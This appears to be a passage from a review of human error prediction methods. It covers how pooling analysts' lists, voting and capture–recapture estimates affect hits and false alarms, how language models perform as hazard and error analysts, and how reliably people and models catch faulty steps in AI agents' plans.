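Voting could have removed most of the false alarms. If the researchers had kept only errors that at least five of the eight engineers predicted, and the engineers' judgements had been independent, only two or three false alarms would have remained. But this rule would have kept only about half of the reported errors, whereas the pooled table includes 91% of them. Harris and colleagues also say they counted a hit if at least one analyst had predicted the error. Merging predictions this way can explain the 52 hits but not the four false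 alarms, so neither method explains both.

The figure of 52 hits is believable on its own, since the engineers' lists had up to 214 entries each and together would probably cover most reported errors. A certification team that merged eight such analyses could therefore expect few misses, but would also have to review far more than four false alarms.

### Pooling different methods

*Predicting pilot error on the flight deck*, by the same research group, also pooled students' predictions from HET, SHERPA, human error HAZOP and HEIST in what it calls a "multiple analysts and methods approach". The combined lists had an SI of 0.69, not significantly higher than HET's 0.66 on the first occasion and 0.65 on the second.

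The researchers cannot have made the combined lists by simply merging typical students' whole lists. On the second occasion, students using HET had a hit rate of 0.89, significantly higher than that of the combined lists. A merged list that included all of a typical HET student's predictions would have a hit rate at least as high as that student's. The researchers must have left out some predictions or combined them in another way, but they do not explain how pooling reduced the false alarms.

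If the combined lists scored 0.69 with a hit rate below 0.89, their false alarm rate was below 0.51, compared with about 0.59 for HET on the second occasion (0.89 + 1 − 2 × 0.65). The combined lists probably gained their small advantage by being more selective, whereas merging makes a list less selective.

The researchers recommend using several methods and several analysts, but their experiment changed both at once, because each combined list drew on several students and each HET score came from one. Comparing the combined lists with lists pooled from the same number of HET students would show whether the other methods added anything. This matters because training people in four methods takes much longer than training them in one.

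### More credible risks, and more noise

Pooling also significantly improved the poor results of individuals using Net-HARMS, and Dallat and colleagues conclude that the method is highly valid when an organisation pools its analysts' work. Predictions were judged against an expert analysis, so the participants' pooled predictions were closer to the experts' but not necessarily to the events that would harm someone.

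An earlier thesis, *More than People, Equipment and Environment* (Dallat, 2018), tested Net-HARMS with human factors researchers and with practitioners who lead outdoor activities such as camping and rafting. It also supports using several analysts, concluding that this is central to identifying the highest number of credible risks. But merging lists can only increase that number, so a higher number alone does not show that the merged list is better. A reasonable share of its entries would also have to be credible.

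*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* objects that combining several analyses may add hits, but if the analyses are unreliable it will "equally" add false alarms, because "aggregating noise produces more of it". This argument about accident analysis applies just as well to error prediction. How far it holds depends on whether analysts' false alarms overlap more or less than their hits, and on the rule the organisation uses to combine the lists.

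### Merging, voting and discussion

An organisation can keep every error that any analyst predicted, or only those that several analysts predicted. The table below uses the totals for the 36 TAFEI students to estimate what a randomly picked panel of five could expect under three rules. The false alarm figures are ranges because the published totals do not show whether about 21 of the group's false alarms concerned the same error or different ones.

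| | One student | Five: anyone predicted it | Five: at least two did | Five: at least three did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 9) | 4.4 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| False alarms | 1.5 | 3.5–5.3 | 1.6–2.3 | 0.5–1.2 |
| Share of predictions that came true | 74% | 59–69% | 73–80% | 79–89% |
| SI | 0.73 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.74–0.75 |

Merging raises the number of hits by about three-quarters and more than doubles the number of false alarms. The objection about noise is therefore partly right, but merging is still worthwhile here, since the panel gains about three hits for two to four false alarms. The trade-off gets worse as the panel grows. Because few real errors are left to find, five more students would add only about half a hit, but up to three more false alarms.

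Majority voting discards the errors that most analysts overlook, which are the ones a panel is supposed to add. If five students keep only the errors that at least three of them predicted, they find hardly more errors than one student does, though they raise fewer false alarms. Only five of the nine observed errors were predicted by more than half of the students, so a majority vote would tend towards five hits however large the panel became.

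Requiring two votes out of five works better. The panel then finds nearly two more errors than a single student, with about the same number of false alarms or slightly more. Students using SHERPA averaged 15 false alarms, so with that method a rule like this might justify losing some hits. Where a missed error could kill someone, merging all the predictions is safer, and the number of votes can still help the team decide which entries to examine first.

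Voting has worked better in tasks with one right answer. Blanchard (2024) reports in *Collective intelligence increases diagnostic accuracy in a general practice setting* that pooling independent diagnoses from several general practitioners improves accuracy. A vote will find the correct diagnosis if doctors choose it more often than any other, even when many of them are wrong. But a list of possible errors has many right answers, and an error that only one analyst names may be as real as one that all of them name.

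Group discussion, which the carpal tunnel surgeons used, is a third option. It seems to add few new items. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) argue in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* that finding defects is more an individual activity than a group one, and cite experiments in which inspection meetings uncovered few defects that inspectors had not already found alone. A meeting may still help remove false alarms, because a colleague who knows the device can explain why a predicted error is impossible. However, a meeting can also remove a correct prediction if a confident colleague dismisses it.

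Analysts should therefore write their own lists before they meet. If they start with a discussion, the first suggestions will influence everyone's thinking, and the panel will lose some of the independence that makes it useful. Separate lists also record who predicted what, which the team needs for voting and for estimating how many errors the whole panel missed.

### Estimating what everyone missed

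A merged list does not show how complete it is, but the overlap between the original lists gives a clue. Suppose that one analyst finds 20 real errors, a second finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The first analyst found 10 of the second's 15 errors, or two-thirds. If the first analyst also found two-thirds of all the errors, the 20 errors on that list are two-thirds of the total, which must be 30:

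Estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two analysts have named 25 different errors between them (20 + 15 − 10), so an estimated five remain that neither has named. Biologists developed this method, known as capture–recapture, to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch are marked. Software engineers adapted the method to estimate how many defects remain in a document after an inspection.

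When the lists are short, a small change in the overlap changes the estimate a lot. If the two analysts had shared eight errors instead of ten, the estimated total would be 37.5. Douglas Chapman's correction reduces the bias in small samples by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end. It gives 21 × 16 / 11 − 1, or about 29.5, for the original example. El Emam and Laitenberger simulated two-person code inspections under 48 sets of conditions and found Chapman's version the most suitable. Using it to decide whether to inspect the code again gave better results than never reinspecting.

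### Why the estimates are too low

The calculation assumes that an error found by one analyst is no more likely than any other error to be found by the other analyst. This assumption fails when the analysts share training or experience. It also fails when some errors are easier to notice than others, even if the analysts have had no contact and have no common background.

Suppose a task has 20 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and each of two analysts has an 80% chance of finding each obvious error and a 20% chance of finding each subtle one. On average, each analyst finds 20 errors, 16 obvious and 4 subtle. They have about 13.6 in common, nearly all obvious. The estimated total is 20 × 20 / 13.6, or about 29, although there are 40 errors. Together the analysts have found about 26, so by this estimate about three remain, when the true number is nearly 14.

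The TAFEI results allow a check of the method against a known total. Two randomly chosen students had about 4.4 hits each and shared 2.6 of them. This overlap suggests about 7.4 real errors, but observers saw nine. Together the two students found just over six, so the method would have estimated that they missed about one error when they actually missed nearly three.

Briand and colleagues ran a larger test with software professionals at NASA, who had separately searched requirements documents for defects, including one document with 27 known defects and another with 29. The researchers formed every possible panel of a given size from the inspectors' results and compared each panel's estimate of the number of defects with the true number. The median estimates were consistently too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. *A Comprehensive Evaluation*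 (2001), a fuller study of inspection data, again found that estimates from small panels could be substantially too low.

Estimates improved when the calculation allowed some defects to be harder to find than others. With four or five inspectors, the best calculations of this kind had median errors of 5% to 16%. Allowing for differences in the inspectors' ability added little, but Briand and colleagues warn that this may not hold elsewhere, because such differences did not seem to matter much in NASA's very mature environment. Hit rates differed widely, however, among the engineers who used SHERPA.

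In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam made the estimate more accurate by sorting faults into groups and using past experience to correct it. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006) drops the assumption that inspectors work independently and models their results as correlated. Without some such correction, the estimate is best read as a minimum. The team has good reason to keep looking if it suggests that many errors remain, but a low estimate is weak evidence that the list is complete.

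A software inspector can usually confirm a defect by checking the document again, but nobody can confirm a predicted error before people use the device. The analysts' lists therefore contain false alarms, which also enter the calculation. When the false alarms on two TAFEI students' lists are included, the estimated total rises from 7.4 to between 11 and 12, more than the nine real errors. False alarms that only one analyst raises push the estimate up, while shared blind spots push it down, so an estimate may look plausible only because these effects cancel out.

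Planting known defects among the real ones avoids relying on overlap. If inspectors find 80% of the planted defects, they have supposedly found 80% of the real ones too. Harlan Mills proposed this for software testing in 1972, but Briand and colleagues cite the criticism that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones, which makes the search look more thorough than it was. For error prediction, an organisation could instead ask its panel to analyse an existing device whose users' errors have been recorded, provided that nobody on the panel has seen the records. If the new device is similar, the panel's hit rate on the existing one would be a better guide to what it misses than any calculation from its own lists.

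## Language models as error analysts

A language model can go through a checklist of error modes in minutes, and an organisation can run it as often as it likes. This makes models attractive as cheap analysts, either singly or as a panel. Since 2023, researchers have tested them on HAZOP, STPA, human reliability analysis (HRA) and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, analysts list the ways each part of a process could fail and rate the risks. No one seems to have published a test of a model using SHERPA or TAFEI.

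No published study appears to have scored a model's predictions against errors people later made. Researchers have nearly always compared the model's output with an expert's list or asked experts to grade it. The resulting scores therefore measure how far models agree with experts, who may themselves be wrong.

### Tests against expert analyses

*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini) the same diagram of a chemical process and the same prompt. All four worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one that experts had prepared, yet only 19% to 37% of the models' accident scenarios were valid. A worksheet can resemble an expert's and still be wrong because changing one word can make a scenario invalid. For example, "inlet valve fails closed, so flow increases"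 makes no sense, but it differs by only one word from "inlet valve fails open, so flow increases". Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. At the validity rates above, between 7 and 13 of those would be valid.

Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, looked for risks that earlier expert analyses of an automated radiotherapy planning system had missed. Each team member chose a model to question (ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or one of two open models), and together they collected 190 possible failures. They threw out 44 as vague, implausible or irrelevant and merged 67 duplicates, which left 79 new ones. Only three of these exceeded the team's threshold for high risk, and all three concerned unclear responsibility. In two, staff assume that the software or a colleague does the checking, and in the third,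 nobody is assigned to check the outlines that the software draws on the patient's scan.

The study gives no hit rate, because the team removed any failure that the earlier analyses had listed. It is unclear how many they removed, since 190 − 44 − 67 already gives the final 79. Staff at two South African clinics found several of the new risks plausible but had not encountered most of them in practice. Experts also steered the models through many queries, so the 79 failures show what experts and models can find together.

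Results for STPA depend heavily on how much of the work people do first. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a system in which people complete the first two steps and a model then lists unsafe control actions, such as braking too late after a rejected take-off. Reviewers marked 39 of 50 as correct and useful, six as correct but useless and five as incorrect. The example came from the STPA handbook, which may well have been in the model's training data, and the reviewers marked only what the model wrote, so the results don't show what it missed. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found weaknesses in both ChatGPT and Gemini when they worked alone. For instance, the models failed to build on their own answers to earlier prompts.

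The HRA test is the closest in subject to human error identification. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, had Claude Opus 4.1 write two nuclear accident scenarios and then analyse the operators' possible failures with IDHEAS-ECA, a method from the US nuclear regulator. Two experts in the method reviewed the result and did not consider the model's six failure events incorrect, but said it had divided them too finely. The model had also skipped the narrative, the timeline and the task analysis, and mixed in terms from other HRA methods. Hildebrandt and Arigi report no count of hits or misses and no repeat of the analysis.

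Skipping the task analysis matters because Hollnagel and colleagues found that the coverage of their predictions depended on it. Language models can produce something similar to a task analysis when asked. *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026) compares business process diagrams by models and human experts. Average quality was similar, but the models' diagrams varied much more.

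The largest test, *SAFARI* (2026), also used some of the newest models. Wu, Wang and colleagues collected 3,000 cases from car-industry risk assessments, all about a car that produces drive force when it should not. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, described the hazard and rated how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be and how easily people could avoid it. A standard table converts the three ratings into a safety class, from QM, which requires no special safety measures, up through A, B and C to D.

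GPT-5.5 had the best score for the safety class, a macro-F1 of 0.26. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and weights rare and common classes equally. A few simple rules, such as giving any case with a pedestrian the highest severity, scored 0.17 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Two engineers who reviewed the reference labels agreed on about 90% of them, but both were reviewing the same existing analyses, which makes agreement easier.

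Wu and colleagues conclude that models write plausible hazard descriptions but rate risk poorly. Their scores for the descriptions are weaker than this conclusion suggests. The models nearly always named the right people at risk, but the best score for following the expert's chain of causes was 0.20 out of 1, or about 1.8 on the original five-point scale. The models may have lost some marks for details they never received. In one example, the expert's text mentions a downhill road that does not appear in the scenario as printed.

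In the radiotherapy study, models rated risks far higher than experts did. Their average severity rating was 7.3 out of 10, compared with 4.1 for the experts, and their overall risk number was about three times as high (110 compared with 36). Part of this gap arose because the team kept the higher number whenever two suggestions overlapped.

Some developers use another model instead of an expert to evaluate a model's output. In *HARNESS* (2025), GPT-4 scored 20 AI-written hazard reports for work at US Department of Energy sites. It gave them 5 out of 5 for accuracy and 3 out of 5 for completeness. A model can detect that a report omits a hazard only if it can identify that hazard itself, so it is a weaker standard than an independent expert.

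### Tests with people using the device

*Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) came closest to testing predictions against real behaviour. Ten people and two models, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked through tasks in a language-learning app and a trip-booking app while explaining each step. Each person did six tasks in one of the apps.

GPT-4 completed every task, Gemini 97% and the human participants 88%, and both models took fewer steps than the participants. But in 16 runs the models mentioned only three points of confusion, while the participants mentioned ten. Watching a model use a device is therefore a poor way to find out where people will struggle. The participants' total of ten does not fit their published average of 7.5 each. Five people used each app, so that average implies at least 15 different points, unless it includes repeated mentions.

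Asking the models directly worked better. In a second experiment, they rated how confusing each screen was as they went along. The odds that a participant had found a screen confusing were 5.5 to 7.5 times as high for screens GPT-4 flagged as for other screens, depending on the run. For Gemini, the range was 2.2 to 5.5.

An odds ratio limits the sensitivity index (SI) but does not determine the hit rate. For an odds ratio R, the highest possible SI is √R / (1 + √R), which the analyst reaches when the hit rate equals one minus the false alarm rate.

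| Odds ratio | Highest possible SI |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (Gemini, worst run) | 0.60 |
| 5.5 (GPT-4, worst run; Gemini, best run) | 0.70 |
| 7.5 (GPT-4, best run) | 0.73 |

At best, GPT-4 did about as well as the students who used TAFEI on the vending machine for the first time. This comparison is rough because the tasks and standards differ. Both models are also now old.

Zhong and colleagues also compared the models' predictions with the confusion that participants expressed, which is not the same as error. One participant went to the wrong tab for a lesson on food and drink because she wrongly remembered seeing it there. An error like this can happen without any sign of confusion. The researchers recorded participants' paths through the apps, so the same data could show whether the models had predicted the wrong turns.

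Zhong and colleagues also cite SimUser, an earlier system that simulates users with a language model. They report that it found 80% of the usability problems that 48 people had uncovered, but they give no figure for its false alarms.

Researchers have used real errors to test language models on a different task, checking finished work. In a hospital trial by Shen (2026), DeepSeek-R1 found 117 genuine errors in emergency radiology reports, and 56.5% of its warnings were correct, which implies about 90 false alarms. But these reports already contained the errors, whereas an analyst has to predict errors from a description of the task.

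### Repeating the same analysis

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different findings. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, Platt, Luchs and Nizamani (2025) measured this variation by having GPT-4o, a model from 2024, check the source code of 30 websites against ten usability principles in three separate sessions. Two sessions agreed on average 84% of the time about whether a site broke a principle. However, the model reported a problem in more than 80% of its answers, so much of this agreement would be expected by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.50. The sessions gave the same severity rating only 56% of the time.

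Kappa was even lower for single principles, averaging 0.47 for "error prevention", the most consistent of the ten, and 0.08 for "help and documentation". The overall kappa is higher than the kappa for any single principle because the model reported problems with some principles more often than others, and repeating that pattern counts as agreement. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a designer who wants to know whether a particular site breaks a particular principle.

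Platt and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of almost exactly zero for the same yes-or-no answers. They say this is not a calculation error, but it almost certainly is, because with three nearly complete sets of yes-or-no answers, alpha should be almost identical to Fleiss' kappa, which was 0.50.

A newer model was more consistent on an easier task. In *ARIA* (2026), an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 tested a car's infotainment system, running six scenarios five times each. Three scenarios gave the same outcome in all five runs, and two gave the same outcome in four. Most of the variation came from runs that stopped before reaching a verdict. The task was easier because the agent was checking what a device did, which leaves less room for variation than predicting what a person might do.

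The consistency of a model's answers seems to depend heavily on how open-ended the question is. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) describes a test in which DeepSeek answered 44 questions about a scientific paper eight times. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, answers to factual questions averaged 0.92, answers to descriptive questions 0.75, and answers to all questions 0.66. "Which errors could occur at this step?" is an open-ended question, so its answers would probably be among the less stable.

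As with human analysts, a score can stay steady while the list of findings changes. *Digital Twin-Assisted Mapping of ICS Telemetry to ATT&CK for ICS* (2026) reports three runs of two methods for identifying attacks on industrial control systems. One method found 70%, 70% and 50% of the attack techniques, and the other found 70%, 50% and 70%. The two methods had the same average, but the techniques they found changed from run to run.

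Changing the instructions can have a larger effect than repeating them. Wu and colleagues gave each model the same worked examples with and without a request to write out its reasoning before answering. With the request, the models wrongly put 41% of class A, B and C cases in QM, up from 15%. Yet one model, Qwen3.5-122B, chose the correct class in 53% of cases, up from 24%. QM appears to have been a common label, so a model that chose it freely would often be right, much as an analyst who predicts no errors correctly rejects every error that does not occur.

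None of the hazard analysis studies seems to have measured the effect of changing only the order of the checklist. Several report just one result for each model and prompt. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which applies STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA, lists this practice as a hazard because engineers may treat one random sample as a settled result.

People are inconsistent too, but on some tasks they are less so than language models. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) compared a frontier model with human experts on a data analysis task that required writing code. The experts did better on average and their results varied less.

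### Whether different models make the same mistakes

An organisation could merge the results of several runs of one model or add a second model. As with human panels, how much this helps depends on whether the runs or models miss different errors.

Zhong and colleagues published kappa for every pair of runs in their second experiment. The averages below use those values to compare agreement within and between models. For GPT-4 with the task history, the three published values average 0.61, below the 0.64 given in the text.

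| | Two runs of GPT-4 | Two runs of Gemini | One run of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model had the history of the task | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Model saw one screen at a time | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

When the models had the task history, adding a run of the other model gave more varied predictions than running the same model again, though the two models still agreed far more than chance would produce. Without the history, they hardly agreed and their predictions were less accurate. The history may help a model in some of the ways a finished hierarchical task analysis (HTA) helps a human analyst.

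Models may also resemble one another more than experts do. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* compares long answers that three experts and models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families wrote about cancer research papers. The models' answers overlapped significantly more with one another than the experts' answers did. Each model tended to combine points that different experts had made. One model might therefore cover much of what a panel of experts would, but adding a second model would contribute little.

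The radiotherapy results are consistent with this. After the team removed irrelevant suggestions, 67 of the remaining 146 (46%) were duplicates, even though team members had used different models, prompts and background documents.

High overlap is harmless if the models agree because they are right, so researchers need to measure how often models are wrong about the same cases. Suppose two models each miss 40% of the real errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same 16%, and the second model will add 24% of the errors to the list. If both miss the same 32%, the second model will add only 8%.

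The error prediction studies do not report this measurement, but Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the models share some weaknesses. All nine models were poor at judging how easily people could avoid harm, with macro-F1 scores of 0.22 or less, and all nine got worse when asked to write out their reasoning. A majority vote among the models is unlikely to correct a weakness they all share. Because the nine models rated the same 1,000 test cases, researchers could also use the data to calculate how often two models gave the same wrong rating.

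Results still depend on the choice of model. *InterA11y* (2026) tests AI tools that look for accessibility faults on websites. Most of the tools found about 30% to 50% of the faults. Switching the model within a tool changed this share by up to 15 percentage points and the share of false findings by up to 27 points.

A person and a model may complement each other better than two models do. In *User Reviews as a Source for Usability Requirements* (2026), a model that sorted app reviews found most of the ones that human raters considered relevant to usability. It also included others that the raters did not consider relevant, and its mistakes did not tend to fall on the reviews the raters were unsure about. When people and models make different mistakes, each can catch some of what the other misses.

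Some evidence suggests that language models' errors are not entirely different from people's. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that models' reasoning errors fall into categories in proportions similar to people's. But this does not show that a model could predict a particular person's error, because a person and a model can be prone to the same kind of slip without making it on the same problem.

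### Checklists, consistency and accuracy

Giving a model a fixed list of answers can make its output more repeatable. In *Automated Standardization of Legacy Biomedical Metadata Using an Ontology-Constrained LLM Agent* (2026), an agent had to choose terms from a controlled vocabulary for some fields of a record, and three runs agreed more often on those fields. The study measures agreement separately from correctness, since all three runs could choose the same wrong term.

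A list of questions helps less if the questions are vague. In *Towards LLM-Based Usability Analysis for Recommender User Interfaces* (2025), a model judging whether an interface explained its recommendations was inconsistent about how much detail counted as an explanation. Human experts have the same difficulty. *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine* reports that three experts using a list of flaws in exam questions agreed well about negatively worded questions (kappa 0.75) but poorly about long or complex answer options (0.24). Analysts using SHERPA's list would probably agree more about whether a step was "omitted" than about whether that omission is "credible".

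Even clear definitions do not ensure accuracy. *InvestPhilBench* (2026) compares automatic detection of named failures in models' investment reasoning with human labels. The detector found only 22% of the cases of one failure, yet it reported three others more often than an expert did. An overall score could hide this difference, which matters because misses and false alarms call for different corrections.

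A model can also be consistently wrong. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, an agent planned and carried out analyses of clinical data. Three of its plans for the same task had identical gaps. In two of its working modes, every run on that task left out the same 184 cases, because the agent treated a limit as "more than" instead of "at least" or made an equivalent mistake. Running the agent again in the same mode would not have revealed the error.

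The best evidence that a model can apply a rubric as experts do comes from *SAFARI*. Qwen3.6-Max scored hazard descriptions and safety goals on four criteria, and certified engineers scored a sample of 180. The rank correlations were 0.81 to 0.95, and using GPT-5.5 as the judge for some of the outputs made almost no difference to this agreement. But a judge that scores every answer one point too high can still correlate perfectly with the experts. Qwen could also compare each output with an expert's answer, which a reviewer of a new task would not have. The researchers did not test the judge without the rubric, so they cannot tell how much the rubric contributed.

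A proper test would run several models with and without an error checklist, repeat each run, and score the predictions against errors that people had made. Researchers would do better to observe people using a device other than the vending machine and keep the record unpublished until the models had made their predictions. The vending machine data would be convenient, but the observed errors have been in print for years and may be in the models' training data.

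## What the figures imply for reviewing AI plans

The analysts in the human error studies received correct procedures for tasks such as landing an airliner or buying a chocolate bar, and had to predict how people might depart from them. Someone who reviews an AI agent's plan has to judge whether the steps themselves are wrong. Hit rates from ticket machines and cockpits are therefore a poor guide to how many bad steps a plan reviewer would catch, although some of the patterns behind those rates probably apply.

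### Human slips and faulty plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), an agent had to look up a credit card debt, repay $12,000 from a savings account and then check the bill. An analyst using SHERPA would draw on knowledge of how people slip to ask whether a person making that payment could type the wrong amount or choose the wrong account. A plan reviewer would need to know what the user wants, to judge whether the plan names the right account and looks up the debt before paying it.

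SHERPA's error modes also come from human behaviour, and some, such as "misaligned", describe errors in handling physical controls. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), an overview of research on agent failures, mentions agents that repeat the same action in a loop or fail to use a tool's output. It also describes a list of 14 failure modes that researchers drew from more than 1,600 records of multi-agent systems. A list like that is a more natural starting point for a plan checklist than SHERPA's.

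Omissions need particular care because a step missing from a plan leaves the reviewer nothing to mark. In SHERPA, by contrast, "omitted" means that a person skips a step listed in the task breakdown. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model's instructions for selling a share in a jointly owned apartment. The instructions left out the 30 days that the co-owners have to make an offer. A reviewer who checked each written step in turn could easily approve them all. A plan checklist therefore needs questions about the whole plan, such as whether everything the task requires happens before an irreversible step.

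The tested tasks were also short or familiar, and their steps came in a fixed order. An agent may write a new plan for every request and revise it while carrying it out. An error analysis of a ticket machine justifies hours of work because it stays useful for years, but most plan reviews are used only once. People using HET took 62 minutes to analyse 32 steps. At that pace, a 40-step plan would take about 78 minutes, and few reviewers will spend that long on one plan.

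Reviewing AI plans is easier to test than predicting human error in one respect, because a researcher can insert a fault into a plan and see at once whether the reviewer notices it. Researchers who predict a rare human slip may have to watch thousands of uses before it occurs.

Three findings could still apply to reviewing AI plans: reviewers with the same training may differ widely, a reviewer's threshold for raising a concern may shift between occasions, and catching more faults usually means raising more false alarms. All three arise when people make many yes-or-no judgements against a vague standard, as they do when reviewing a plan.

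### A 40-step plan with two bad steps

Suppose a plan has 40 steps, two of which are bad, and a reviewer flags each bad step with probability 0.55 and each good step with probability 0.2. These rates are illustrative. They resemble some SHERPA results, but nobody has measured them for plan review.

On average, the reviewer flags 1.1 of the 2 bad steps (2 × 0.55) and 7.6 of the 38 good ones (38 × 0.2), so only 13% of the flags are on bad steps. The reviewer catches both bad steps 30% of the time (0.55²) and misses at least one the other 70%. The review still provides some information, because a step's chance of being bad rises from 5% to 13% if the reviewer flags it and falls to 3% if not.

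A manager could not tell from the number of flags alone whether this plan has any bad steps. A plan with none would get eight flags on average, and this one gets 8.7.

A second reviewer helps, but less if both reviewers miss the same faults. The table's figures for reviewers with shared blind spots are based on the assumption that half of all bad steps are obvious and half are subtle. Each reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, which again averages 55%. False alarms are assumed to be independent in every column.

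| | One reviewer | Two independent, either flags | Two with shared blind spots, either flags | Two independent, both must flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad steps flagged (of 2) | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Good steps flagged (of 38) | 7.6 | 13.7 | 13.7 | 1.5 |
| Share of flags on bad steps | 13% | 10% | 9% | 28% |
| At least one bad step gets through | 70% | 36% | 54% | 91% |

Two independent reviewers are roughly half as likely as one to let a bad step through, but if the two share blind spots, the improvement is only about half as large. When a plan has two bad steps and both are subtle, a pair with shared blind spots misses at least one of them 87% of the time. Requiring both reviewers to agree before a step is flagged keeps the list of flags short but makes the review much less safe.

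Adding reviewers soon becomes impractical. It would take five independent reviewers to bring the chance of missing a bad step below 5%, and together they would flag about 26 of the 38 good steps. With the shared blind spots in the table, it would take 14 reviewers, who together would flag 36 good steps.

The false alarm rate here is per step, whereas the SHERPA studies calculated it per possible error. If a reviewer checked every step against ten error modes, with an independent 20% chance of wrongly flagging each mode, 89% of the good steps would get at least one flag (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A longer checklist therefore needs a much lower false alarm rate per error mode to remain usable.

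### Users who reviewed agents' plans

In the experiment by He and colleagues, 248 people recruited online worked with an agent on six everyday tasks. GPT-3.5 wrote the plans, three of which were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The table covers the 63 participants who could change neither the plan nor its execution. The shares who trusted the flawed plans were calculated from the published scores for well-placed trust.

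| Task | Experts' rating of the plan (of 5) | Users who trusted it | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Repay credit card | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

These users distrusted 14% of the flawed plans and 13% of the sound ones, which gives an SI of 0.51. A second group of 64, who could correct the agent's actions but not its plan, had an SI of 0.49, so neither group did better than guessing.

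The credit card plan makes this result look somewhat worse than it was. Experts marked the plan down, but it usually worked, so many of the users who trusted it got a correct outcome. That was not true of the currency plan, which nearly nine in ten users trusted. It put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so one transaction never happened.

Plan review cannot catch errors that an agent makes only while carrying out a sound plan. For the trip to Japan, the plan was sound and even a perfect reviewer would have approved it, but the agent usually chose an unsuitable itinerary while carrying it out.

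Another 121 participants could edit the plans before the agent ran them. They repaired the currency plan only occasionally, and about one run in nine then succeeded. They also damaged good plans. The alarm plan's average rating fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8, depending on the group. Among users who left execution to the agent, its success rate fell from 95% to 75%. A false alarm in plan review can lead someone to replace a good step with a bad one, whereas in error prediction it usually wastes a designer's time.

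Experience with language models had almost no correlation (0.05) with well-placed trust in the plans. However, the participants were not professional reviewers, and they earned a bonus of only five pence for each good plan or correct result. Newer models write better plans than GPT-3.5 did, but the remaining faults may be harder to see, so it is unclear whether users would do better or worse today.

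### Judging whether a procedure will fail

Chang and colleagues tested models on a similar judgement: whether a procedure of 5 to 15 steps contains a failure serious enough to prevent it from reaching its goal. Three trained annotators reviewed 200 procedures written by models. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of annotators on 83.7% of the flawed procedures and 82.4% of the sound ones, which gives an SI of 0.83. Individual annotators agreed with their colleagues about as often, 84.7% to 88.5% of the time.

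This is far better than the users of the GPT-3.5 plans did, but GPT-5, unlike those users, could compare each procedure with a reference version taken from a web page. Someone who reviews an agent's plan for a new task has no such reference, and if one existed, the agent could follow it. The annotators also used the reference, so errors in it could have misled both them and the model.

Even with an SI of 0.83, many of GPT-5's warnings would be wrong if most plans were sound. If one plan in 20 were flawed, only about 20% of its warnings would be right. However, only about 1% of the plans it approved would be flawed, compared with 5% of all plans.

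### Finding the faulty step

A reviewer who knows that a plan is flawed must still find the flaw. The closest research is on locating errors in logs of runs that have already failed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Step accuracy is the share of logs for which a method names exactly that step. Agent accuracy is the share for which it names the agent that made the error, which is easier because each agent may take many steps.

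Accuracy in finding the step where an error occurred is low. *FALAT* (2026) presents a method that searches a log by tracing how later steps depend on earlier ones. At its best, it found the right step in 46.0% of algorithm-generated logs and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, scored 38.8% and 18.9% without the method. In the hand-crafted logs, the method named the right agent 73.0% of the time, so it often identified the agent that had gone wrong without finding the step.

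Current models may do better, though larger models did not reliably score higher in these tests. Many wrong answers were close to the right step, which still helps a person who can read the surrounding steps. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) therefore reports a second score that accepts any answer within a set distance of the true step. Chance can inflate such scores, since a random guess in a 40-step log could be right 28% of the time with an allowance of five steps either way.

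Reviewing a plan is harder than the log analysis in this research, for two reasons. First, a log records the result of each action, so a method can work backwards from a visible failure, whereas a plan contains only intentions. Second, the methods are given runs already known to have failed. The test set in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) consists of 184 failed runs, each with one decisive error. Because a method must name one step per run, the test can't show how often it would raise a false alarm about a sound run, and it gives no credit for finding a second fault. However, a plan is usually shorter than a log, which can run to hundreds of steps.

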